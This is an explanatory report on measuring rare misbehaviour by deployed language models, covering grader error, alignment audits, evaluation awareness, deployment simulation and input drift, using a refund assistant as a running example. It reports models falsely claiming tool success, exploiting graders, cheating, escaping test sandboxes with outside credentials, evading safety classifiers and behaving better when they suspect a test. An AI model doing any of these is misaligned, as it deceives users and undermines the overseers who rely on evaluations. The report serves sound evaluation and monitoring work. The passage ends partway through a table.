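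The correction is more useful for common behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often pairs drawn from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Its classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The second figure is a specificity of 96.8%, so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the classifier flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. That is acceptable if similar pairs are common, but a classifier with the same specificity would be useless for estimating the rate of an event that occurs once in a thousand conversations.

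### Having people read the flags

The retailer can avoid most of this trouble because its grader flags only about 590 of the 100,000 conversations. Staff can read each one, compare it with the payment records, and keep the 90 correct flags. They then don't need to know the grader's specificity, because they have removed the false alarms by hand.

The false claims that the grader missed are among the 99,410 unflagged conversations. If staff read 3,000 of these at random, they will probably find no false claims, since only about ten of the 99,410 contain one. Finding none would be compatible with false claims in up to 0.1% of the unflagged conversations, or about 99 missed claims, so the full sample would contain between 90 and 189 false claims. This range, 0.09% to 0.19%, is much narrower than the formula's 0 to 0.59%, but it does not yet include the chance variation in the full sample.

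Staff can use payment logs to search more efficiently. In the running example, every false claim follows a failed refund attempt, and the sample contains about 500 conversations with such an attempt. The grader left about 410 of these unflagged, and by reading them all, staff find the ten missing claims. This brings the total to 100 false claims in 1,000 conversations read, whereas 1,000 conversations chosen at random would contain about one. The estimated rate is 0.1%, with an interval of about 0.08% to 0.12% from sampling alone. A real assistant might also announce a refund without calling the payment software, so staff should still read some conversations that have no failed attempt.

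All this depends on the staff being right, and people make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People who assessed the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. The retailer's staff can check the payment records, so they need a second reader mainly to decide whether an ambiguous sentence claims a refund.

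### When the count is zero

Suppose that staff read every flag one week and reject them all. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is *r*, the chance that *n* independent conversations contain no case is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100,000 conversations the bound is 0.003%, or up to 30 false claims among the retailer's million weekly conversations.

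The bound applies only to cases that the grader can detect. If the grader's sensitivity is 90%, the bound rises to about 0.0033%. If the grader cannot detect some type of false claim, perhaps one in a language it handles badly, a count of zero puts no limit on how often that type occurs.

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) tested an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand, using conversations generated by software. They work for Lumivate, the agent's vendor. An automatic gate that decides whether the agent passes flagged none of 100 conversations. The rule of three would put the upper bound at 3%, but reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The correction formula could not have corrected the estimate, because when a detector flags nothing, it returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is.

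The rule also requires the conversations to be independent of each other. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that interactions with a deployed model are dependent, because users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops and updates change the model's behaviour. If the retailer's 100,000 conversations came from 20,000 customers with five each, and the model misbehaved in either all or none of each customer's five, the sample would be equivalent to only 20,000 independent conversations and the bound would rise to 0.015%.

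An analyst can allow for such clusters by resampling whole groups when calculating an interval for a rate above zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled its 82 papers 10,000 times instead of treating its 65,704 pairs as independent. The retailer could resample customers, or days if payment faults affect many customers at once.

### How far to trust a grader

Developers often report how frequently a grader agrees with people, but agreement is a poor measure of a grader's accuracy when the behaviour is rare. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with the retailer's staff on 99.9% of conversations and miss every false claim. The retailer needs separate figures for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, measured on its own traffic.

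Zhang and colleagues investigated the gate's failure and found that the grader had noticed many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of these notes concerned the contents of the shopping cart or the step at which a customer confirms an order. The grader's criteria had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the scores affected the gate, because its engineers had connected it only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. The gate's zero is therefore weak evidence of how well a language model can spot defects, but it does show that a company needs to test the whole chain from the conversation to the reported number.

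The grader also did worse when it had to compare several turns of a conversation. It caught some made-up statistics and replies in the wrong language, which appear in a single message, but rarely caught the agent wrongly saying that an item was in the cart. Detecting a false refund claim also requires comparing turns, because the assistant's message must be checked against an earlier reply from the payment software. The retailer should therefore give its grader the entire conversation, including the software's replies.

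Criteria can also flag conversations they were not meant to flag. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treat Claude as an authority over them, but their classifier also flagged the reverse, users who made Claude call them "Master". These were the second most common group among the flagged conversations that the researchers sorted by role. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI traced one low score for hateful content to requests for translations of hateful text, which its policies allow. The retailer would have a similar problem if its criteria did not distinguish "I have issued your refund" from "I have requested your refund". It should test any change to the criteria's wording on conversations that people have already labelled.

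A grader may also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two graders mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On biology questions, a Gemma 4 grader had a *J* of 0.18 for the Gemma answers and 0.53 for the Qwen answers. Mistral Large, which is unrelated to Gemma, showed a similar gap, with 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Blind spots shared by the two Gemma models may therefore have contributed to the gap, but they cannot be the whole explanation.

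Such gaps matter when a company measures the grader's errors on one model and reuses the figures for another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing them led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the rate in a hand-labelled sample and uses the grader only to refine it. It performed better in simulations with weak graders. But it would give the retailer little to start from, because a hand-labelled random sample would contain so few false claims.

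The retailer faces this problem whenever it changes the assistant's model. Suppose the new version makes false claims at the same rate, 0.1%, but phrases its messages differently, and the grader's specificity falls from 99.5% to 99.4%. The share of messages the grader flags rises to 0.69%. If the retailer still uses the old specificity, it will report a false-claim rate of 0.21% and conclude that the rate has doubled.

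An update to the grader can have the same effect, even when the old and new versions rank replies in a similar order. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored replies for alignment from 0 to 9 and counted scores below 3 as misaligned. The scores from their grader, Qwen 3 32B, had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from GPT-4.1-mini. This suggests that the two graders rank replies similarly, but not that they would find the same rate of misalignment. If a second grader scored every reply one point lower, the correlation would be perfect, yet more replies would fall below 3. Before switching graders, the retailer should run both versions on the same week of traffic and the same hand-labelled conversations.

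### Two published measurements

Sharma and colleagues published one of the largest measurements of possible user harm in real traffic. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from consumer use of Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

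Of the three kinds of distortion Sharma and colleagues measured, the most common at the severe level was "reality distortion potential", in which the model confirms a delusional belief or presents fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. This is only potential distortion, since a transcript seldom shows what the user came to believe. In a narrower group, 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%), users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, they showed signs of having acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues regard these last two figures as probable lower bounds, because users may not notice the harm or return to report it.

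The intervals account for sampling error but not grading errors. To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 English-language conversations on seven scales. Opus chose the same level as this person in 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. Fifty conversations are too few to test how accurately Opus rates such rare events. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the 110,233 retained conversations as severe, it would produce about 1,100 false cases, nearly as many as the total counted. Because Opus was usually within one level, many of those false cases would probably be moderate rather than harmless. The finding that such conversations occur is therefore more reliable than the exact rate.

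The first filter, by contrast, makes the estimated rates too low. In a separate test on rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those the full classifiers labeled moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it discarded the same share in the main sample, the estimated rates would need to rise by roughly an eighth. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as highly precise estimates.

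The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of traffic. A change in the mix of topics could therefore change the overall rate even if the model behaved as before.

OpenAI's GPT-5 card gives a less complete measurement, because OpenAI published only the relative change in sycophancy. In early A/B tests, OpenAI took a random sample of live responses and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users, and 75% less common among paid users, than with the most recent GPT-4o. This showed that OpenAI could track sycophancy in real traffic, which had been unclear after the April 2025 episode. But a fall of 69% could mean from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 0.1% to 0.031%, and the number of affected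 users would differ a hundredfold.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. If a similar score produced the live figures, they were not an independent check, just as the approval ratings were not for GPT-4o. The card's section on sycophancy reports no human check that would rule this out.

The same card defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, which would include falsely claiming that a refund succeeded. In a test with deliberately broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11% of gpt-5-thinking's replies as deceptive, down from 61% for its predecessor, o3. Because those percentages describe replies after a tool has failed, the retailer should compare them with the 20% of failed refund attempts in which its assistant claims success, not with its 0.1% rate among all conversations.

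## Checking whether pre-release alignment scores predict behaviour after release

Sampling live conversations can show how often a model misbehaves only after release. Before then, developers rely on tests, which they often summarise in an alignment score. Suppose the retailer's supplier offers a new version of the model with a better score than the current one. The retailer wants to know whether the new version will make fewer false refund claims, which is a question about the score's predictive validity. Testing this means using the score to forecast the rate of false claims before release, measuring the actual rate afterwards, and checking whether the forecast was closer than a simple guess, such as last month's rate.

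### How an automated audit produces a score

In an automated behavioural audit, one language model, the investigator, tests another, the target, in simulated situations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions for each target model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator can write the system prompt, play the user, invent the replies of software tools, write the opening words of the target's answer, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. A grader then rates each transcript on roughly 30 dimensions of safety, honesty and character, and the score for each dimension is the average rating across sessions. When Anthropic announced its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, it also published a single overall level of misaligned behaviour.

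In a scenario for the retailer, the investigator might tell the target that it is a shop's assistant, ask for a refund as a customer, return an error from the payment software, and then ask whether the money is on its way. The grader gives a low rating if the target admits the refund failed and a high one if it claims the refund went through.

Averages can hide rare, serious cases. Suppose the scale runs from 1 (harmless) to 10 (severe). If 23 of 2,300 sessions score 10 and the rest score 1, the average is 1.09. If 207 sessions score 2 and the rest score 1, the average is also 1.09, although no session scored above 2.

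The score also doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs after release, because the scenarios are edge cases that people wrote rather than a sample of real traffic. A refund attempt fails in 0.5% of the retailer's conversations. If a tenth of an audit's scenarios involved failed tools, such failures would be 20 times as common in the audit as in those conversations. The audit might still rank two models correctly, but the retailer could not convert their scores into false claims per week.

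### What recent system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes Opus 5 as the company's most aligned model on the automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Opus 5 also cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. But Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. A retailer worried about false statements could therefore choose the model with the best audit score and get one that does slightly worse than Opus 4.8 on a measure close to its concern.

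The same card reports that Anthropic monitored Opus 5's use inside the company and caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's, even though Opus 5 had better audit scores. This is only weak evidence against the audit's ability to predict behaviour, because the monitoring covered a narrow set of behaviours and a "comparable" rate could still be modestly lower.

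In July Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low". The rating was higher because uncertainty had grown after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not because the audit score was worse.

The newest models are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model with different safeguards. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that, according to Anthropic, this model matched or outperformed recent versions on most alignment measures.

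Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing, where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in its output than in that of any other recent Claude model except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

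### The critique of the Opus 4.8 card

Evaluation awareness is one of three objections in a published critique of Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8. The critique claims that some of the card's verdicts are stated more confidently than its methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. All three objections concern construct validity, because each is a reason why a good audit score might reflect something other than good behaviour.

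**Unseen reasoning.** Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to summarise and screen transcripts from Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a grader rewards the model's answers. In about 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Using a tool that translates the model's activations into words, Anthropic then found signs in about 0.5% of sampled episodes that the model was adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader. Reading the model's written reasoning therefore misses most of this behaviour if the tool is accurate, and an inaccurate tool cannot make up for what the written reasoning leaves out.

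Anthropic agrees that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor a model's awareness of graders. It also notes that the 0.5% figure depends on the prompt and includes cases it considers benign. Opus 4.8 was bad at following instructions about what to include in its reasoning, which suggests that it would have difficulty deliberately hiding a plan there. This supports the card on deliberate concealment, but does not address reasoning that the model never writes down.

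**Underestimated evaluation awareness**

When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 4.8 to distinguish tests from real deployment data, it was right 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic checked whether this awareness affects behaviour by suppressing the activations that represent being tested. Opus 4.8 then became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, deceive without prompting and omit important information. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that earlier model's system card, quotes a similar result for it.

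Anthropic suggests that awareness of a test may make the model slightly more honest and thorough, and it did not find that the model's tendencies led to more misaligned outward behaviour. The critique replies that, if so, some of the model's honesty depends on a condition that disappears after release. The experiment is also hard to interpret, because the changes might come from disturbing the model in general. Anthropic suppressed meaningless patterns of activations as a check, and suppressing one of them reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested about as much as suppressing the real patterns did.

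**Evaluators from the same family.** Besides screening the training transcripts, Opus 4.7 scored its successor on how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. The audit's two investigators were also Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 without safety training. Models with similar training may overlook the same faults, so their agreement could reflect that similarity rather than accuracy.

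Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may inherit the grader's biases. It tested whether the grader was more generous when told that work came from Claude, and concluded that this favouritism did not greatly influence the scores. That test cannot detect a blind spot the grader shares with Claude, which would affect the scores whatever the label. The card addresses the concern better by citing similar evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs ran, although on a smaller set of scenarios. Rescoring the same transcripts with another company's grader would be an easy further check.

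These objections are reasons an audit could fail to predict behaviour after release, but showing that it does fail requires measurements from live traffic.

### How much evaluation awareness could distort a score

Anthropic has since tried to measure evaluation awareness in the audit itself. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). A rating of 6 or higher means the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. In the audit, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

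cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in either direction or size. A short calculation shows why this matters. Let *u* be the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test, and suppose that suspicion halves the rate in 43% of transcripts that are otherwise like the rest. The audit would then measure

0.57*u* + 0.43 × 0.5*u* = 0.785*u*,

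so the rate without suspicion would be 27% higher than the audit's figure. If suspicion prevented misbehaviour entirely, it would be 75% higher. And if suspicion made misbehaviour more likely, the audit would overstate the problem.

Awareness alone probably does not explain the improvement in the sandbox test. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness figure, but Mythos 5.1 used outside files or credentials in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in only 3.3%, nearly as rarely as Mythos 5.2. Awareness and sandbox behaviour were measured in different sets of tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

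An outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a much larger effect in one setting. peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative and chose this line because it had seemed the most revealing prompt change in earlier tests. Other evaluators could easily repeat the test on more tasks.

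Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company has begun building test scenarios from real internal transcripts to make them more realistic. OpenAI researchers have gone further by using real conversations as the test.

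### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. It tests a candidate model on conversations that real users had with its predecessor, in five steps:

1. Draw users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in an environment as close to the live service as possible.
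3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add any important new kind to the list, fix the grader's instructions, and measure how often each behaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, run the same graders on real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were.

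The study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, roughly 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Eleven of its 20 categories of misbehaviour concerned content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing tool results. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had revised the method after the model's release.

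The retailer could apply the same steps to its own logs, but it would have to convert its counts from conversations to replies, because the simulation measures a share of replies. If each conversation contains five assistant replies, 1,000 false claims in 1 million conversations is a rate of 0.1% per conversation but 0.02% per reply. A simulation of 100,000 random replies would contain about 20 false claims.

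It would be more efficient to use only conversations with a refund request, and to end each one at the point where the assistant must act on the request. In a sample of 5,000 such conversations, about 500 refund attempts fail, and the current model falsely claims success in 100 of those. If the new model does so in 60, the forecast rate of false claims is 1.2% of the sampled conversations, down from 2%.

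### Direction and rate

A company deciding whether to release a model first wants to know whether a given misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts exist for only nine of the 20 categories. In those nine, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases with a change at least that large.

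Part of the gap comes from the extremism category, where the challenging prompts produced no unsafe replies from any of the models. They therefore could not indicate a direction, and the study counted all three ties as errors. Without those ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Including small changes also narrows the gap, to 20 of 27 against 16 of 27. The simulation still did better in each comparison, but the number of cases is small.

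The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, the correlation between forecast and measured rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. The next table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured | Closer guess |
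|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Forecast |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | Forecast |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Forecast |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | No change |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | No change |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | No change |

The two categories most like a false refund claim are lying about tools and misrepresenting work completion. The simulation correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which the old rate alone could not have shown. The rate of misrepresenting work completion changed little, so the old rate predicted it better than the simulation did.

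The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

All these comparisons measure outcomes by a grader's labels rather than by harm to users. The same grader produced both the forecast and the result. If it misses half of all false claims both before and after release, the two rates can match even though both are too low. The study therefore tests only whether the simulation predicts the grader's later labels.

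### Why a correlation of 0.91 did not beat "no change"

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The results did not support this hypothesis. The forecasts were better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

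The correlation can still be high despite this, because some misbehaviours are much more common than others. GPT-5.4 showed fabricated facts about 70 times as often as extremism, and the order of the categories hardly changes from one model to the next. Any method that predicts higher rates for the common misbehaviours will therefore score well, including one that copies the old rates. Against the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the assumption of no change. The correlation across categories is therefore almost useless for judging whether the simulation adds anything to the old rates.

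A correlation also ignores errors that affect every forecast alike. If each forecast were exactly half the true rate, the correlation on a logarithmic scale would be a perfect 1. The registered test does penalise such errors. It measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were correct. For a forecast *p* and *K* cases in *N* replies, the loss is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

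and a lower loss is better. Common behaviours have the most influence on the average. The error on fabricated facts alone cost the simulation more than its whole deficit, so without that category it would have come out slightly ahead. That does not rescue the hypothesis, since one could equally remove lying about tools, its greatest success.

The simulation was most useful when rates changed substantially, but a company does not know in advance which rates will change. The simulation predicted the live rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The researchers suspect that their pipeline has a fixed bias that matters most when the true change is small.

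The retailer could see the same pattern. Suppose the rate of false claims in refund conversations is 2% before release, the simulation forecasts 1.2%, and the rate after release is 1.6%. The simulation correctly predicted a fall, but its forecast was too low by a factor of 1.33, while the old rate was too high by a factor of only 1.25. The simulation would have helped the retailer decide whether to adopt the model, but the old rate was the better estimate of how many customers would be affected.

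The simulation's rate forecasts were more accurate than those from the challenging prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One was a programming error that had made the challenging prompts look worse. The other was a copying error that had recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better in the comparison with the old rates. Before the corrections, the p-values were 0.006 for the challenging prompts and 0.20 for the old rates. Publishing all the versions makes the study more credible and shows how much a result based on 20 categories can depend on one number.

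### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because users' conversations have changed since the sample, or because the simulated environment differs from the live service. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply to conversations from its own deployment as well as to those from GPT-5.2's. They then made three comparisons:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, simulated, against its live rate | Differences between the simulated and live environments |
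| GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations against GPT-5.4 on its own, both simulated | Differences between the two sets of conversations |
| GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, simulated, against its live rate | The full forecast error |

Differences between the simulated and live environments caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers think the main cause was that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. The two kinds of error can cancel each other, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

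The age of the conversations also matters, because rates often vary widely within one model's lifetime. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period and now suspect that the most recent traffic would have given better forecasts.

Software tools are the hardest part of the environment to copy. The retailer cannot let an untested model issue real refunds, so the test has to simulate the payment software's replies. In live use, one refund attempt in ten fails. If only one in a hundred failed in the simulation, the current model would make 10 false claims in 5,000 refund conversations instead of 100. The forecast would then be a tenth of what it should be, even if the grader and the sample had no faults.

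OpenAI tested a possible solution on about 120,000 coding tasks from its own employees. A second language model simulated the tools' replies, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool replies, and read-only versions of network services. Another model then received one real and one simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of them, where 50% would mean that it could not tell the two apart.

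This shows that the simulated replies looked real to one model, but a realistic reply can still report success where the actual software would have failed. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in the simulation and in its real work at OpenAI, which is better evidence. The retailer could make the same check by first running its current model in the simulation and comparing the misbehaviour rate with the one it already knows.

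### Whether the models recognised the simulation

Since the simulation uses real conversations, it should contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2. They gave a fresh copy of the model the full record of each session and asked whether it came from a test or ordinary use. The model identified 98.9% to 100% of sessions from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The evaluations included coding problems, mathematics questions and alignment tests. The model mostly relied on obvious features, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

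The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In alignment evaluations, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained a statement that the model was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about the oversight process appeared in 62% to 76% of those evaluations and in 0.12% of real conversations.

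All three rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic, so the simulated conversations looked far more like ordinary use than the traditional tests did. However, the comparison used GPT-5.2 on its own earlier conversations, which is easier than placing a new model in conversations that another model began. Two of the three measures also relied on the model's written reasoning, and the objection about unseen reasoning applies to both.

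### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers usually cannot obtain a company's user conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access. The team used each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 to regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

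Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They differed from the live rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to detect a 50% increase in the rate of a particular failure.

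Outsiders also lack the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they judged honesty and similar behaviours. For those categories, hiding the reasoning raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging for independent auditors, but all the models and conversations came from OpenAI's products, so WildChat may work less well for another company's models. Old chats also contain few examples of a model using software tools, as a refund assistant does.

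The retailer does not need a public substitute if it keeps its own conversations and its supplier gives it early access to the new version. The retailer's logs contain the right customers, products and requests.

### New and rare failures

The simulation is also meant to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has thought to track. Only one significant new kind, calculator hacking, appeared in ChatGPT traffic during the study, beginning with GPT-5.1. The automatic search found it in a simulation of that release, but only in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found nothing new.

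Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new behaviour could be before this search might miss it. They assumed that the search would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, and allowed for up to ten new behaviours. The resulting threshold is 0.00286%, or an expected 20 cases in the sample, because a behaviour at that rate has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The calculation is sound, but the assumption is generous, because one success with a fairly common behaviour does not show that the search would detect any other behaviour after ten cases.

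Random sampling is likely to miss much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, but at the retailer's volume it would occur about five times a year. The simulation would need about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

Researchers can improve the odds of catching rare failures by sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. If the retailer raised the share of conversations with a failed refund from 0.5% to 10% of the sample, it would count each false claim in those conversations as a twentieth of a case. This works only for risks that someone has foreseen and that past conversations can trigger. If the new version of the assistant could also change a customer's delivery address, old conversations would not show how it might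 misuse that ability.

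## Detecting changes in the inputs and in the model

A forecast made before release assumes that the customers, the software and the model will stay much as they were in the simulation. Any of them can change after release, often before the operator has measured an effect on behaviour. Four kinds of change matter for the refund assistant, and each shows up in different data.

| What changes | Example | Data that reveal it |
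|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A sale brings twice as many refund requests | Customers' messages: topics, languages, missing order numbers |
| The right answer to the same input | The retailer cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, so a customer who asks after three weeks should now hear "no" | Fresh labels, or a record of policy changes |
| The model | The supplier replaces the model or changes how it runs | Replies to the same test prompts, sent repeatedly |
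| The prompt, tools or retrieved documents | Staff edit the prompt, an engineer changes an error code, or a help page goes out of date | Version logs, tool error rates, comparisons of stored documents |

Practitioners usually call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the right answer "concept drift". Some sources, including *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, also call concept drift "model drift", which can be confusing because the model itself may be unchanged.

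Banks have long had to separate these two kinds of drift. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 5 of 100 new borrowers will default within a year, and many more do. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives two possible explanations. The bank may have attracted a different mix of borrowers, or borrowers with the same characteristics may have become riskier. The bank can check the mix at once, but it must wait for the defaults to learn whether the risk has changed.

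A change in measurement can also look like a change in customers. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender runs a credit check on everybody, which adds an enquiry to every file and makes all borrowers look riskier. Similarly, if the retailer updated the software that sorts messages by topic, it could mistake the effect of the update for a change in its customers.

The retailer can detect its own changes without statistics if staff record them. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software it depends on, because thresholds and surrounding code can change the output as much as the model can. For the refund assistant, the record should include the prompt, the payment software's error codes and the help pages the assistant can retrieve.

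### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is a common measure of input drift that came from credit scoring. An analyst sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share in a reference period with its share now. If *e* is the reference share and *a* the current share, the formula, as Arize's *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?* gives it, is

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*),

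where Σ means adding up the results for all bins. A bin whose share stays the same adds zero, and any other bin adds a positive amount. The next table applies the formula to the retailer's sale, with three topics as the bins.

| Topic | Ordinary week | Sale week | Contribution |
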